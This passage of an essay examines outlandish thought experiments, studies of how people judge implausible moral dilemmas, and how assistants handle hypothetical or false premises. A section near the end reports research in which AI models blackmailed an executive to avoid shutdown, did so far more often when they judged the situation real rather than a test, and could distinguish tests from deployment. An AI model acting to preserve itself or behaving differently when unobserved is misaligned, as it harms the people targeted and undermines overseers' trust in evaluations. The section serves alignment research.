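That last point doesn't refute Parfit. Two things can always occur together even though only one of them produces a given effect. Every animal with a heart also has kidneys, but only the heart pumps blood. If people value survival because it preserves their memory and character, that is still their reason even if only a living brain can preserve those things.

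Another complaint is that the stories leave out too much. Wilkes raised it about a world in which people divide like amoebas. A reader would need to know how often people divide, whether anyone can predict or prevent it, and what becomes of marriage and property, but the story includes none of this. Jonathan Dancy, in *The Role of Imaginary Cases in Ethics*, questions the step from the imagined case back to a real one. Even if we judge the imagined case correctly, a real case that shares all its relevant features may also have others that change the verdict. Dancy concludes that an imaginary case can show only that a feature can matter, and that it may matter in the real case.

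Newspaper reports and court judgments also leave out details, so incompleteness isn't a fault peculiar to impossible cases. A missing detail matters if it would change the reader's judgment. Dancy's warning is serious for anyone who wants to apply a verdict from one case to another, but it does little to protect a universal principle from counterexamples. A single exception makes "A right to life always outweighs control over one's body" false, however different other cases may be.

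Others doubt the judgments themselves. People learn to judge right and wrong from promises, quarrels and illnesses, so their reactions may be worthless in cases unlike any they learned from. Goodenough (2011), in *The trouble with thought experiments*, argues that far-fetched cases face particular problems, above all when they assume something impossible. On the website AskPhilosophers, Allen Stairs gives an example from Thomson's paper on abortion, in which "people seeds" drift through the air and take root in the furniture. He asks whether anybody knows what their moral views would be in such a world.

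Stoner and Swartwood reply that a scenario's strangeness is a poor guide to how hard it is to imagine. They describe a seven-footed alien with a snout who lands on Earth and asks the way to the library. Nobody hesitates to say that killing and eating the alien for the taste would be wrong, and that judgment is enough to refute the belief that only humans matter morally. By contrast, most Americans today would struggle to imagine the life of someone born into slavery, although millions of people lived it.

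They also deny that judgments about cases are data about an external moral world. They think a case only reveals a conflict among beliefs a person already holds, so it doesn't matter that the story doesn't depict reality. This seems to answer only half of the objection. If someone's reaction to the teleporter is noise, giving up a sound principle to fit it would make their beliefs more consistent but worse. The reaction has to deserve some weight of its own, and the critics were asking how much.

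Dennett has a more precise complaint about the words "possible in principle". In *Consciousness Explained* (1991) he notes that a stainless steel ladder to the moon is possible in principle too. The phrase lets an author skip a difficulty that may have changed the reader's judgment. His best-known target is the philosopher John Searle, who imagined a man in a room answering questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding a word. Readers tend to picture a man with a manual, but a program that could really hold a conversation would be vast and many-layered. Dennett thinks that if readers pictured such a program, it would no longer seem obvious that nothing in the room understands Chinese.

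How much this weakens the teleporter case depends on how the scanner's difficulty bears on the question. Recording a whole brain is far harder than recording a thousand neurons, but it is not obvious why that should affect whether the person on Mars is Parfit. If the scanner gets some neurons wrong, however, the replica may have gaps in his memory or a changed temper, and calling him "exact" would hide differences that a traveller would want to know about.

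### What separates good cases from bad ones

Stoner and Swartwood propose three conditions that any case must meet, realistic or not. Most of the intended audience must be able to form a definite judgment about it. They must be willing to stand by that judgment after some reflection. And the judgment must really conflict with the belief under attack.

Stoner and Swartwood's examples of failure are instructive because they have little to do with physics. Nothing is impossible in Parfit's "Fifth Earthquake", where you can save your child from collapsing wreckage by crushing a stranger's leg. You could also save yourself by crushing her other leg, but you choose not to. Stoner and Swartwood can't tell whether you act wrongly, partly because the story never explains why the stranger refuses to help. Another of Parfit's characters cares about all future pain except pain on a future Tuesday. Readers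 quickly call him irrational, but they should trust that verdict less once they try to imagine his life, in which he spends every Wednesday arranging agonies for a future Tuesday, when he will beg to be spared.

James Rachels's case does not meet the last condition. One man drowns his young cousin in the bath for an inheritance, and another, who came to do the same, watches his cousin slip and drown. The two men seem equally bad, and Rachels inferred that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. But Shelly Kagan pointed out that a factor can make no difference in one case and a large difference in another. Doctors who would let a dying patient die but would not give a lethal injection need only believe that the difference matters for such patients, and Rachels's case does not refute that belief.

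By these standards, the Branch-Line Case is better than the simple teleporter. Nearly everyone agrees that the man on the video screen is a different person from the man on Earth, but the philosophers surveyed disagree about the simple version. The simple version is therefore useful for finding out what somebody believes, but weak as a refutation of anyone's view.

Jakob Elster's *How Outlandish Can Imaginary Cases Be?* (2011) concerns how far a case may depart from reality. Walsh's *The Non-Identity Problem and the Admissibility of Outlandish Thought Experiments* (2020) uses Elster's contrast between "conceivabilists," who allow any case a person can conceive of, and "realists," who allow only cases that could plausibly occur. Realists hold this view either because they think moral principles exist to guide action in this world or because they think our intuitions fail outside it.

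Walsh disagrees with both camps and thinks that whether a bizarre case is admissible depends on its purpose in the argument. It may serve as a counterexample, lead people towards a general conclusion, or clarify what they already think. In Plato's *Republic*, a ring that makes its wearer invisible clarifies what people think by separating those who value justice for itself from those who only fear getting caught. The fact that no such ring exists is not a reasonable objection to using it this way.

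The same kind of story can be out of place elsewhere. Walsh imagines a man who argues that a pregnant woman should have no more say than the father over whether the pregnancy continues, because in a world of artificial wombs neither parent would carry the child. He may be right about that world, but the dispute was about what say women should have now, and his story removes the fact that the answer depends on, which is that women carry pregnancies.

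### Whether a counterexample has to be possible

*Must Hypothetical Counterexamples Be Possible?* argues that philosophers have assumed a requirement here without defending it. The paper sets out the usual form of a counterexample:

1. If theory T is true, then if C happened, P would be the case.
2. It is false that if C happened, P would be the case.
3. So T is false.

An argument of this form has no premise that C is possible. Robert Nozick's "utility monster" is a good example. The monster gets so much more happiness out of everything than anyone else does that utilitarians, who want to maximise total happiness, would have to give it everything they own. Most people think that would be wrong. A proof that no such creature could exist would do little to rescue utilitarianism, because the objection is that the theory treats the wrong thing as a decisive reason.

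The second premise faces a technical difficulty. On the standard account by Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, "if C happened, P would be the case" is true when P holds in the possible situations that are most like ours and in which C happens. If C is absolutely impossible, there are no such situations, so every statement of this form is true by default, and the second premise fails for every impossible C. The paper replies that people have good reasons for finding some of these statements true and others false. For example, it is true that if 2 + 2 were 5, an accurate calculator would show 5. The paper also concedes that someone who denies that square circles can exist need not be moved by an imagined one, since that just assumes they are wrong.

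The reply is persuasive for simple examples, but it would also allow a great many other counterexamples. The paper describes "deontology monsters", hypothetical creatures with a moral duty to break promises and violate rights, and suggests that they would refute almost any general theory of ethics. That looks like a reason for caution, because an author could refute any principle by stipulating a creature to which it doesn't apply.

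Most scenarios that people bring to an assistant don't raise this problem. The Stalnaker and Lewis account runs into trouble only when C is absolutely impossible, as a contradiction is. A teleporter is at worst physically impossible. It works in some possible situation with other laws of nature, and statements about what would be right in that situation can be true or false in the ordinary way. Physicists also use physically impossible cases. Parfit mentions Einstein, who asked what he would see if he travelled beside a beam of light at the same speed. He should have seen a wave standing still, which the accepted equations of electromagnetism did not allow. No one can travel at that speed, but the question exposed a conflict in the physics of the day. Parfit thought that impossibility can still make a case irrelevant, and that whether it does depends entirely on what the case is supposed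 to show.

### Theory and policy

The clearest misuse of an imaginary case is as a guide to action. In the "ticking bomb" scenario, the police hold a man who knows where a bomb is, and torture is certain to make him reveal it in time to save thousands of people. Many people think torture would be permissible here. Stoner and Swartwood accept that this counts against the principle that torture is always wrong, but think it gives an intelligence agency no guidance. Real interrogators don't know whether they have the right man, whether there is a bomb or whether he will tell the truth. Henry Shue, a philosopher who has written on torture since the 1970s, says the scenario distorts reality by adding good features and removing bad ones. He once wrote that "artificial cases make bad ethics". By 2005 he had narrowed this to a warning against basing institutional preparations on such cases, which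 seems right.

Hansson's *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* (2020) explains why the same story can suit one task and mislead in another. An example bears on a theory only if it falls within the situations the theory is meant to cover, so the way butterflies fly can't refute a theory of how birds fly. Utilitarians usually intend their theory to cover every thinking being in every situation, so teleported people and utility monsters count against it. Neither would count against a theory meant only for human beings as they are. Hansson complains that philosophers mostly assume the wider scope without arguing for it, and that a theory adjusted to handle bizarre examples may do worse in real life.

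Hansson thinks such speculation does direct harm in medicine and public policy, because attention is limited. Ethicists who study the brain have written a great deal about mind reading and remote control, while patients with electrodes in their brains faced the more pressing question of whether the treatment might change their personality. Speculation of this kind often rests on what Hansson calls a mere possibility argument: an action could lead to disaster, so nobody should take it. But someone can construct such an argument for or against almost anything. In 1969 a scientist warned that "polywater", a newly reported substance that soon turned out not to exist, might convert all the water on Earth into more of itself.

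Hansson's choice of example has aged badly. He saw no credible way to build an interface that worked with more than a tiny fraction of the brain's activity, and that may still be true. But the Texas decoder, which came only three years later, already raises privacy questions. A speculative topic can become practical faster than a critic expects, so a rule against speculation in policy needs regular checks on what engineers can do.

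Wagner describes how a theory of survival could do damage when doctors consult an advance directive, a document in which people state how they want to be treated if they can no longer decide. If survival depends on psychological continuity, a patient with late-stage Alzheimer's disease may no longer be the person who signed the directive, and doctors might conclude that it has no authority. Wagner thinks nobody should draw this conclusion from intuitions about impossible transplants. Dancy's point supports him. The teleporter case may show that memory can matter to survival, but it leaves out a real patient's body, family and earlier wishes.

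These disputes stem from a disagreement about what morality is. Pogge (2007), answering the same question on AskPhilosophers as Stairs, contrasts two views. If morality is a timeless system that binds all agents in all possible worlds, even the strangest imagined creature can supply a counterexample. If it is a practical arrangement that helps people who live together settle their differences peacefully, we could dismiss even the question of what we would owe each other if only five million people lived on Earth.

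Pogge adds that the practical view doesn't rule out every unlikely device. Frances Kamm imagined a machine that saves children's lives when someone puts in $500. The machine could stand on an ordinary street in a world otherwise like ours. Because no charity is involved that might waste the money, someone who still refuses to pay can't blame inefficient charities, and the only question left is whether well-off people must give. Teleporters change more than that, but on the practical view they can also help isolate a moral question if the story leaves the rest of family life as it is.

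### Answering the parent

The writer of message A leaves several things open, and an assistant can settle most of them by stating its assumptions. It can take "exact" to include the child's memories and character, so that the answer is about survival and not about a defective copy. It can assume that the machine destroys the child's body too. It can also assume that the machine never malfunctions, because a dull objection about safety would distract from the interesting one. If the writer wanted to discuss a one-in-a-thousand failure rate, they can say so in the next message.

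An assistant should ask why the family is making the trip, or at least answer for two possible reasons. If they are going on holiday, even a modest chance that the machine kills the child seems reason enough not to use it, because the child gains so little. If the child will die within days on Earth and doctors on Mars have a cure, the parent risks only those few days, and sending the child seems much easier to defend. The child's age matters too, since a sixteen-year-old may have views about personal identity that a parent should respect. An assistant might also mention the Branch-Line Case, in which the original is left behind to die after the copy has arrived. If seeing this happen to their child would horrify the parent, they probably don't believe that a copy is enough, and they have to explain why destroying the original sooner would be better.

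The answer depends on what makes the copy the same child and on how much risk a parent may take with someone else's life, not on whether anyone could build the machine. Explaining quantum states would not help with either question. The impossibility starts to matter when the conclusion is applied to a real situation. If the writer went on to ask whether a grandmother with dementia is still the person who made her will, the assistant should not apply its conclusion about the Mars case to her.

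Some variations undermine the question itself. Suppose the writer adds that the child on Earth and the child on Mars are the same person, and that one dies while the other lives. One person would then be both alive and dead at the same moment, and the assistant has to point out this contradiction before it can answer. Or suppose that parents could restore any child from a scan made that morning, and the writer asks whether it would still be neglect to leave a toddler alone by a pond. This is consistent, but what people call neglect depends on a drowned child being gone for good. An assistant can say that the child's pain and fear would still count against the parent, and that the ordinary idea of neglect doesn't settle the rest.

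## Whether judgments change when a dilemma seems unreal

Critics of outlandish cases suspect that people judge them differently from realistic ones. Psychologists have tested this, mostly with the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is about to kill five workers, and you can pull a lever to send it down a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge version, you can stop the trolley only by pushing a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Whatever a person's reasons, psychologists call sacrificing one to save five "utilitarian", because it does the least harm overall, and refusing "deontological", because it keeps to a rule against killing regardless of the outcome.

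Bauman, McGraw and colleagues (2014) worried that the fanciful and sometimes absurd settings of these dilemmas affect how people approach them. People may not take the story seriously, nothing like it happens in their own lives, and it may prompt different thoughts and feelings than a real decision would. Körner and Deutsch (2022), in *Deontology and Utilitarianism in Real Life*, cite evidence that the lever version amused about a third of participants and the footbridge version about two thirds. Few people would be amused by a real choice about who dies, though they could still give the same answer.

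### What readers do with an outcome they doubt

Körner, Joffe and Deutsch (2019), in *When skeptical, stick with the norm*, wrote a plausible and an implausible version of each dilemma, with the same actions and stated consequences. In two experiments with 417 participants in total, the implausible versions led to more deontological judgments. The researchers had two possible reasons for expecting this. Readers might resist a story that seems to push them towards a conclusion, or they might weigh costs against benefits but not believe the benefits they read about.

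Some arithmetic shows how the second could work. Suppose Anna thinks it is acceptable to kill one person only if she expects this to save at least four. If pushing the stranger stops the trolley with probability p, she expects it to save 5p people, so she will approve only if p is at least 0.8. In the story, the push is certain to work, so p is 1. But a real human body probably wouldn't stop a trolley reliably, and if Anna privately puts p at 0.5, she expects to save only 2.5 people and refuses. Her refusal looks like a principled objection to killing, but she refuses because she doubts that the push would work.

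There is good evidence that people rely on their own sense of what would happen in a dilemma, even when they are explicitly told the outcome. *Intuitive Probabilities and the Limitation of Moral Imagination*, by Ryazanov, Knutzen and colleagues, reports this effect across seven studies with 968 participants. Their conference summary, *Certain Outcomes, Uncertain Intuitions* (2018), reports that participants substituted their own probability estimates, which influenced their moral judgments. *Decisions in moral dilemmas* (Shou and Song, 2017) reports that people also estimate the probabilities differently in lever-type and footbridge-type cases. So part of the well-known difference in how people judge these cases may come from doubts about whether the action would work, rather than from a moral distinction between pulling a lever and pushing a person.

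Spelling out a dilemma's outcomes can greatly change people's judgments. The Psychonomic Society's *When more information leads to greater willingness to sacrifice* describes an experiment in which some participants read a version that gave all the consequences of every option. Their odds of sacrificing one person to save five were nearly 20 times higher than with the usual, less complete wording.

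Doubt about outcomes doesn't fully explain people's judgments. Körner and Deutsch had 545 German-speaking participants rate 15 standard dilemmas and 38 that the researchers had based on history. The more plausible a dilemma seemed, the more acceptable people found the action it proposed, with a correlation of 0.49 across dilemmas. But the proposed action was the deontological one in 12 of the 53 dilemmas, so plausibility may make any proposed action seem more acceptable. The pattern also has clear exceptions. Participants found the standard transplant dilemma, in which a surgeon can kill one patient to save five with his organs, about as plausible as the lever version of the trolley problem (3.8 and 4.0 on a seven-point scale), but they rated pulling the lever 4.0 for acceptability and the transplant only 1.6.

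Which part of the story seems unreal also matters. In *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment*, Carron, Blanc and Brigaud (2022) asked 140 French participants whether a doctor should take a life-saving treatment from one patient to save five others. Half read about an oxygen shortage during the Covid-19 pandemic, which was happening at the time, and half read about an antibiotic shortage after bacteria got into a city's water. Participants rated the Covid version about one point more realistic on a six-point scale, but the two groups' moral answers did not differ.

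In a second experiment, with 320 students, Carron and colleagues also changed how believable the action was. In one version, the treatment was certain to save all five patients and the story explained why nothing else would work. Another version left both points open. Students were more willing to take the treatment from the one patient in the first version, whether or not the story mentioned Covid.

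If a strange setting matters less than doubt about what each choice would lead to, a dilemma about a teleporter that reliably works as described may distort judgment less than one about a man who stops a trolley with his body. This is an extrapolation, because these experiments used trolleys, hospitals and wars rather than machines that break the laws of nature.

### Real shocks and real money

Even a plausible dilemma can be hypothetical. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) gave 192 students in Belgium what seemed to be a real choice. Each student saw two cages wired to an electroshock machine, one holding five mice and the other holding one. After 20 seconds, the five mice would get a very painful but nonlethal shock unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. No mice were actually shocked. Another 83 students from the same pool read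 a description of the situation and said what they would do.

Of the students who faced real cages, 16% left the shock with the five mice instead of redirecting it to one. Of those who only imagined the choice, 34% said they would leave it with the five (p = .017). This fits the experiments on plausibility, in which people were also less willing to harm one to spare several when the situation seemed less real.

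Doubt about the outcome probably isn't the reason here, however. After the experiment, the students who had faced the cages said they had been 55% sure, on average, that no shock would come. But this doubt affects both options equally. If the machine works with probability q, the expected number of shocked mice is 5q if the student does nothing and q if the student presses the button, so pressing cuts the expected number to a fifth whatever the value of q. In the footbridge case, by contrast, the stranger's death is certain and only the rescue is in doubt. Bostyn and colleagues found that the students' scepticism made no difference to the results, which is consistent with this reasoning. They suggest instead that people with no experience of such choices misjudge what they would do, or that the wish to look good influences hypothetical answers more than real choices.

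The study also made the stronger claim that answers to hypothetical dilemmas don't predict what people do. All the students had rated ten standard dilemmas. Those who favoured utilitarian answers were more likely to say they would press the button in the imagined mouse case (odds ratio 2.14, where 1 means no relationship). In the real case the relationship was weaker and not statistically significant (1.35). But a significant result in one group and a nonsignificant one in another don't show that the groups differ. When Evans and Brandt (2019) tested the difference directly, it was not significant. In *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?* (2019), Bostyn and Roets conceded that the study was too small to settle the matter.

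In a later study, *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, Bostyn's group had 794 people choose between letting two volunteers receive a painful but safe shock and redirecting it to a third. This time the shocks were real. People's answers to hypothetical dilemmas moderately predicted their choices. When participants faced the same choice again, about a third switched, mostly to spread the pain more fairly. Bostyn recounts in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality* that others gave reasons the standard dilemmas don't allow for, such as that the two volunteers at least had each other.

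People's answers to hypothetical dilemmas can predict their choices years later, when real money is at stake. Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, retested 301 people who had answered ordinary trolley problems online four to five years earlier. In the new study, the trolley threatened other participants' one-dollar bonuses, and some of the choices had real consequences. People who had consistently minimised deaths in the earlier study were more likely to minimise lost bonuses (one-tailed p = .003).

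This is a demanding test of whether judgments are stable, but the moral choice is easier, because destroying a stranger's dollar is very different from killing him. People seem to have noticed the difference. Those who did well on puzzles that reward reflection were less likely than others to be consistent utilitarians when lives were at stake in the hypothetical dilemmas, but more likely to be when bonuses were at stake. They may have kept the same principles in both cases and applied a rule against killing only where someone would die.

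### Models that suspect a test or a story

A language model, too, can be asked for its opinion on a dilemma or can come across one while working with tools such as email. In its 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*, Anthropic placed models from several companies in fictional workplaces. In one scenario, the model read emails revealing that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Models often tried to blackmail him.

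The researchers also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test or a real deployment. It used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was being tested. The researchers did not control what the model concluded, so something else about a run may have led both to the blackmail and to the statement that the situation was real. Anthropic came closer to a causal test later in 2025, when it suppressed internal directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were linked to recognising artificial scenarios. Harmful behaviour then became more common in some tests.

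Fiction may have the opposite effect from a test. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated why the Claude 4 models had resorted to blackmail. They think the models' safety training consisted almost entirely of chat and gave little guidance on how to behave when using tools, so the models fell back on what they had learned from their original training text. On this account, the models treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as such stories tend to go, with an AI that turns on its makers.

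Two results support this explanation. In a test that gave Claude Sonnet 4 a chance to sabotage cancer research, the model behaved harmfully much more often when the prompt gave the AI a different name, although the rate was still quite high under the name Claude. Training on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs also reduced harmful behaviour, even though none of the stories were about blackmail. Combining such stories with documents about Claude's constitution reduced one experimental model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

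So it isn't enough to know that a model regards a situation as unreal. A model that suspects a test may behave better than usual, and one that takes itself to be a character in a thriller may behave worse. (Taking a deluded user's messages for fiction is a related mistake.)

Kutasov and colleagues also found that a model's advice and its actions are related, but that its actions don't automatically follow its advice. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to do harm in scenarios much like those used to test it. This reduced the average rate of harmful behaviour only from 22% to 15% across tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3%.

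A different kind of example worked just as well with far less data. In these conversations, a user faces an ethical dilemma, such as whether to get around a rule for a good cause, and the assistant only gives advice. A model trained on them blackmailed and sabotaged less when it acted on its own, even though no example showed an AI in that position. The improvement depended on the quality of the advice. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the rate of this behavior stayed at 19%.

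Anthropic has used these methods in its production models since Claude Opus 4.5, which scored zero on the same tests. Kutasov and colleagues say this doesn't rule out harm in situations the tests don't cover. Still, their results suggest that good reasoning about somebody else's dilemma can carry over to a model's own conduct, so the way a model discusses hypothetical cases may have practical effects.

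### The same values under different facts

A model that applied one set of values to real situations and another to tests and stories would have to tell them apart. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have rated the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human judges. Newer models may do better, but some real situations look staged, and people who want a model to misbehave can tell it that the situation isn't real.

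Mistaking a real situation for a test can also do far more harm than the reverse. A model that blackmails a real executive could ruin someone's life, but it usually loses little by declining to blackmail an imaginary one. Even if the model thought a situation was 95% likely to be a test, the 5% chance that it was real would be reason enough not to send the blackmail email. Anthropic accordingly asks Claude, in its constitution, to behave the same way whether or not anyone is testing it.

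Consistency also makes a model's answers informative. A company tests a model to find out how it will behave later, and it can't learn that if the model then sets aside the values it showed in the test. Similarly, if the assistant judged imaginary children by standards it would never apply to real ones, its answer wouldn't help the parent who asks about the teleporter to understand what makes a person survive.

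A model can act differently in fiction and in real life while holding the same values. It can write a blackmail letter for a villain in a novel because nobody will receive it. If the model has an email account and the letter has a real recipient, the same concern for people's privacy and freedom rules out writing it.

The facts inside a scenario can change the right answer too. An author can stipulate that an action is certain to work, that there is no alternative and that nobody else will be affected. These things are hardly ever true in real life, which is the reason for much ordinary moral caution. An assistant that applies this caution to the scenario replaces the stipulated facts with realistic ones, as readers do when they doubt that the stranger will stop the trolley. If someone asks whether to push the stranger given that it will certainly work, replying "you could never be sure of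 that" doesn't answer the question.

The effect of stipulated certainty on a judgment depends on why the rule holds. In the ticking-bomb case, certainty changes nothing for people who think torture is always wrong because it treats a person as a mere tool, but it can matter to people who support a ban mainly because real interrogators make mistakes. On the second view, an assistant that approves of torture in the story and refuses to help a real interrogator is consistent. Approval under stipulated certainty therefore doesn't show what a model would do without it, so testers have to match the facts of the real case as well as the moral question.

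If a thought-reading machine like the one in message C shows that your neighbour has decided to kill his wife tonight, may you lock him in his cellar until morning? A reasonable standard is that you may lock someone up only if you have very strong evidence that he is about to do something far worse, nothing gentler would stop him, and he will come to little harm.

First suppose the question is a puzzle. The machine never makes mistakes, and the neighbour will certainly kill his wife unless someone stops him. You can't reach her or the police before morning, and the cellar is warm and safe. The story meets every part of the standard, so you may lock him in. Doing so takes away one night of his freedom and saves her life. Objecting that no machine can read thoughts through a wall would miss the point.

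Now suppose that the neighbour is real and you have the best technology that exists. Even if he cooperated with the Texas decoder, it would give you only the gist of what he imagined. A man who pictures a murder may be remembering a film, so the image is very weak evidence that he plans to kill. You can also phone his wife or the police instead of locking him in the cellar, where he may panic or fall on the stairs. The wife's life and the husband's freedom matter as much as they did in the puzzle, but the case now fails every part of the standard, so it would be wrong to lock him in. If you have other grounds for fear, such as threats you heard him make, you should call the police.

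An assistant can make this dependence explicit by answering, "Yes, if the machine never makes mistakes and nobody can reach his wife." That answer is complete for a philosophy student, but the "if" does little to protect someone who believes they own such a machine, because they already think the first condition is true.

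## Supposing a thing and believing it: when a false premise needs correcting

The word "if" usually marks a supposition, a premise someone takes as given for the sake of a question without believing it. Message A opens with one, and its writer doesn't claim that a teleporter exists, so there is nothing in the message to correct. Someone who makes a sincere assertion presents a statement as true of the actual world, and can be mistaken. On its face, "I have a device that picks up my neighbours' thoughts" is an assertion.

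Pretending can use exactly the same words as asserting. A novelist could type message C in a character's voice without claiming that it is true. Context such as a stage, a book cover or an earlier message about chapter three usually shows that the writer or speaker is pretending, but message C comes with no such context.

Presupposing is harder to notice. To presuppose something is to treat it as already settled while talking about something else. In Message B, the writer asks about a job but takes for granted that they have a faster-than-light drive to finish. A presupposition typically survives when the sentence is negated. "My drive is not nearly finished" still implies there is a drive. Stalnaker (2002), in *Common Ground*, gives the example of Alice, who can't come to a meeting because she has to pick up her sister at the airport. Bob disagrees, replying that the sister can take a bus,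 but he still accepts that Alice has a sister.

In the same way, an assistant can reject everything a user proposes without correcting the impossible premise. "No, keep your job until the drive has passed its tests" would be good advice for somebody with a new diesel engine, but here it treats the drive as something that might pass. Telling the writer of message C to stop listening has the same fault.

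### How an unchallenged premise becomes shared

Philosophers and linguists talk about the common ground of a conversation, which Rubio-Fernandez and Harris (2026), in *Common ground*, define as the information that the participants treat as background for the purposes of their interaction. Stalnaker first describes it as whatever everyone believes, believes that the others believe, and so on. He then replaces belief with acceptance, which means treating a statement as true for some reason, perhaps only for a while. He does this because people often talk on the basis of things they don't believe, as when a debater grants a point for the sake of argument or a scientist ignores friction. In this version, a statement is common ground if everyone accepts it for the purpose of the conversation, everyone believes that everyone accepts it, and so on.

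On this account, the common ground between the writer of message A and the assistant can include the assumption that a working teleporter exists, even though neither believes it.

Lewis (1979), in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, explains how a conversation can take on a premise that nobody has stated. He compares conversation to baseball, in which the score determines what the players may do next. A batter who walks to first base after only three balls breaks the rules, and his walking doesn't produce the fourth. The rules of conversation are more flexible. If someone remarks that all Fred's children are asleep, and nobody has mentioned that Fred has any, the missing presupposition "springs into existence" and the remark is acceptable, provided that nobody objects. Lewis calls this accommodation. It requires no evidence, so the speakers now treat Fred as a father whether or not he is one.

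Listeners don't have to object to every false presupposition. In one of Stalnaker's examples, Alice looks at Bob's baby daughter and asks how old "he" is, and the obvious response is to correct her. In another, she tells Bob at a party that the man drinking a martini is a philosopher. Bob knows that the glass contains Perrier, but Alice mentioned the drink only to identify the man, so Bob can leave the mistake uncorrected. He accepts, for the purposes of the conversation, that the man is drinking a martini, though he doesn't believe it. If Alice then asked whether the man was sober enough to drive her home, the contents of the glass would matter and Bob should correct her.

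An assistant that answers message B by comparing the navy with investors has accommodated the drive. Like Bob, it may have done so for the sake of the conversation, but the writer can't know that. Stalnaker later called belief the default setting for acceptance, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) explains. So unless something signals otherwise, a writer will tend to assume that an assistant that accepts a premise also believes it. The "if" in message A is such a signal, but message B has none, so its writer can reasonably conclude that the assistant also thinks the drive is real, and may count this as a second opinion in its favour. Philosophers dispute whether a language model believes anything, but the writer will be misled either way, because that depends on what they take the assistant to accept.

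People often take silence as agreement. *Conversational silence, reconsidered* (Klieber, 2024) examines Sanford Goldberg's view that speakers in a cooperative conversation may assume that a listener who says nothing has not rejected their claim. Goldberg allows exceptions, such as when the matter is trivial or objecting would be rude or dangerous. Klieber thinks silences vary too much for any general rule and that some express dissent. None of Goldberg's exceptions obviously covers message B. A career is not trivial, objecting poses no danger to the assistant, and a person who asks for advice can hardly find a relevant warning rude.

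Klieber, however, is discussing people who say nothing at all, while an assistant that writes six hundred words about patents and naval budgets without mentioning relativity is silent on only one point. Swanson (2016), in *Omissive Implicature*, argues that leaving something unsaid can imply that the speaker had no sufficient reason to say it. A reader given that much detail will naturally assume that relativity is not a problem.

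### The argument for always flagging

These points suggest a simple argument for flagging every impossible premise:

1. An assistant should not leave a user with a false belief that it could easily correct.
2. Answering within a premise can look like endorsing it.
3. So an assistant should flag an impossible premise whenever it meets one.

Lackey (2018), in *The Duty to Object*, makes a good case for something like the opening principle. She argues that if you ought to save someone from starving when it takes only an apple from your kitchen table, you also ought to save them from a false belief when it takes only a small correction. Her example is a colleague who trusts a data set that you know is inaccurate. Even if nothing practical depends on it, the colleague could fairly be annoyed to learn that you knew and kept quiet.

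Lackey thinks this duty to object grows stronger when nobody else is objecting, and when the person who could object has authority. If one guest at a party corrects a mistake about a restaurant's closing time, the others don't need to. A paediatrician has more reason than most people to speak up about vaccines, because parents are more likely to listen. Both considerations apply to chatbots. The conversation is private, so nobody else will correct a mistake if the assistant doesn't, and many users treat the assistant as an expert.

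She also sets a limit, because objecting to every falsehood would take up most of a person's day, and no duty can demand that much. This limit protects the objector's time, which matters little for a program that can add a sentence in under a second, but the reader's time is limited too. Suppose somebody asks for help with a birthday speech and mentions in passing that Einstein failed mathematics at school. He didn't, but correcting this is worth very little unless the story is going into the speech. As it stands, the principle is too strong for trivial beliefs. It also doesn't apply to the writer of message A, who has no false belief about teleporters.

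Answering within a premise can look like endorsing it, but doesn't always. Such an answer asserts nothing about the world as long as both sides understand the frame. In tarot, the Tower card stands for sudden upheaval, and an assistant that explains this has said something true about tarot and nothing about anyone's future. Similarly, a player who announces that a dragon has entered the cave misinforms nobody at the table. Anthropic's term for speaking in a role is "performative assertions", which Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* explains as playing devil's advocate or another character. But if a user asks whether to cancel Thursday's operation because she drew the Tower, the same explanation becomes advice about surgery.

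So the conclusion goes too far. The fact that something can happen doesn't establish what an assistant should do every time, and the conclusion ignores the drawbacks of needless corrections. A reply to message A that opens with a paragraph on quantum states takes up attention the parent wanted to give to the child. It is condescending, because it tells an adult that teleporters aren't real. It may also turn a question about survival into one about engineering. And a user who sees the same disclaimer under every answer will probably stop reading it, even when it matters.

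A defender of constant flagging could reply that an unnecessary sentence does little harm compared with a wasted career. That is plainly right for a single message, but whether it justifies flagging in every message depends on how often premises are false and how reliably a model can identify the false ones.

### How models handle false presuppositions

Researchers began studying questions with false premises before chatbots were common. Kim, Pavlick and colleagues (2021), in *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?*, found that an unverifiable presupposition could explain about 21% of the unanswerable search questions they examined. Their title is an example, since no linguist invented the lightbulb. People who were shown ideal versions of different replies preferred the ones that explained what was wrong with the question. Yu, Min and colleagues (2022), in *CREPE*, found false presuppositions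 in 25% of the questions they collected from online forums. The models they tested were moderately good at finding presuppositions but struggled to tell whether those presuppositions were true.

Another early collection, (QA)², has 602 questions taken from search-engine queries, half of them with false premises. *PreWoMe* (2023) used it to evaluate a method for catching false premises, but scored the method only on questions that contained one. This was a common choice, but it meant that a system that rejected every question would look excellent.

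Later models handled the early questions easily, according to *MultiHoax* (2025), so researchers moved to subtler ones. *Quantum-Audit* (2026) includes 350 questions that contain a mistake about quantum computing. One is based on the false premise that Shor's algorithm solves all NP-complete problems, a large class of hard problems. The algorithm actually solves specific problems such as factoring integers. Claude Opus 4.5 handled 65.7% of these questions correctly and GPT-5.2 Pro 64.9%. Both scored about 80% on open-ended questions without a false premise. These models date from late 2025, and their successors may do better.

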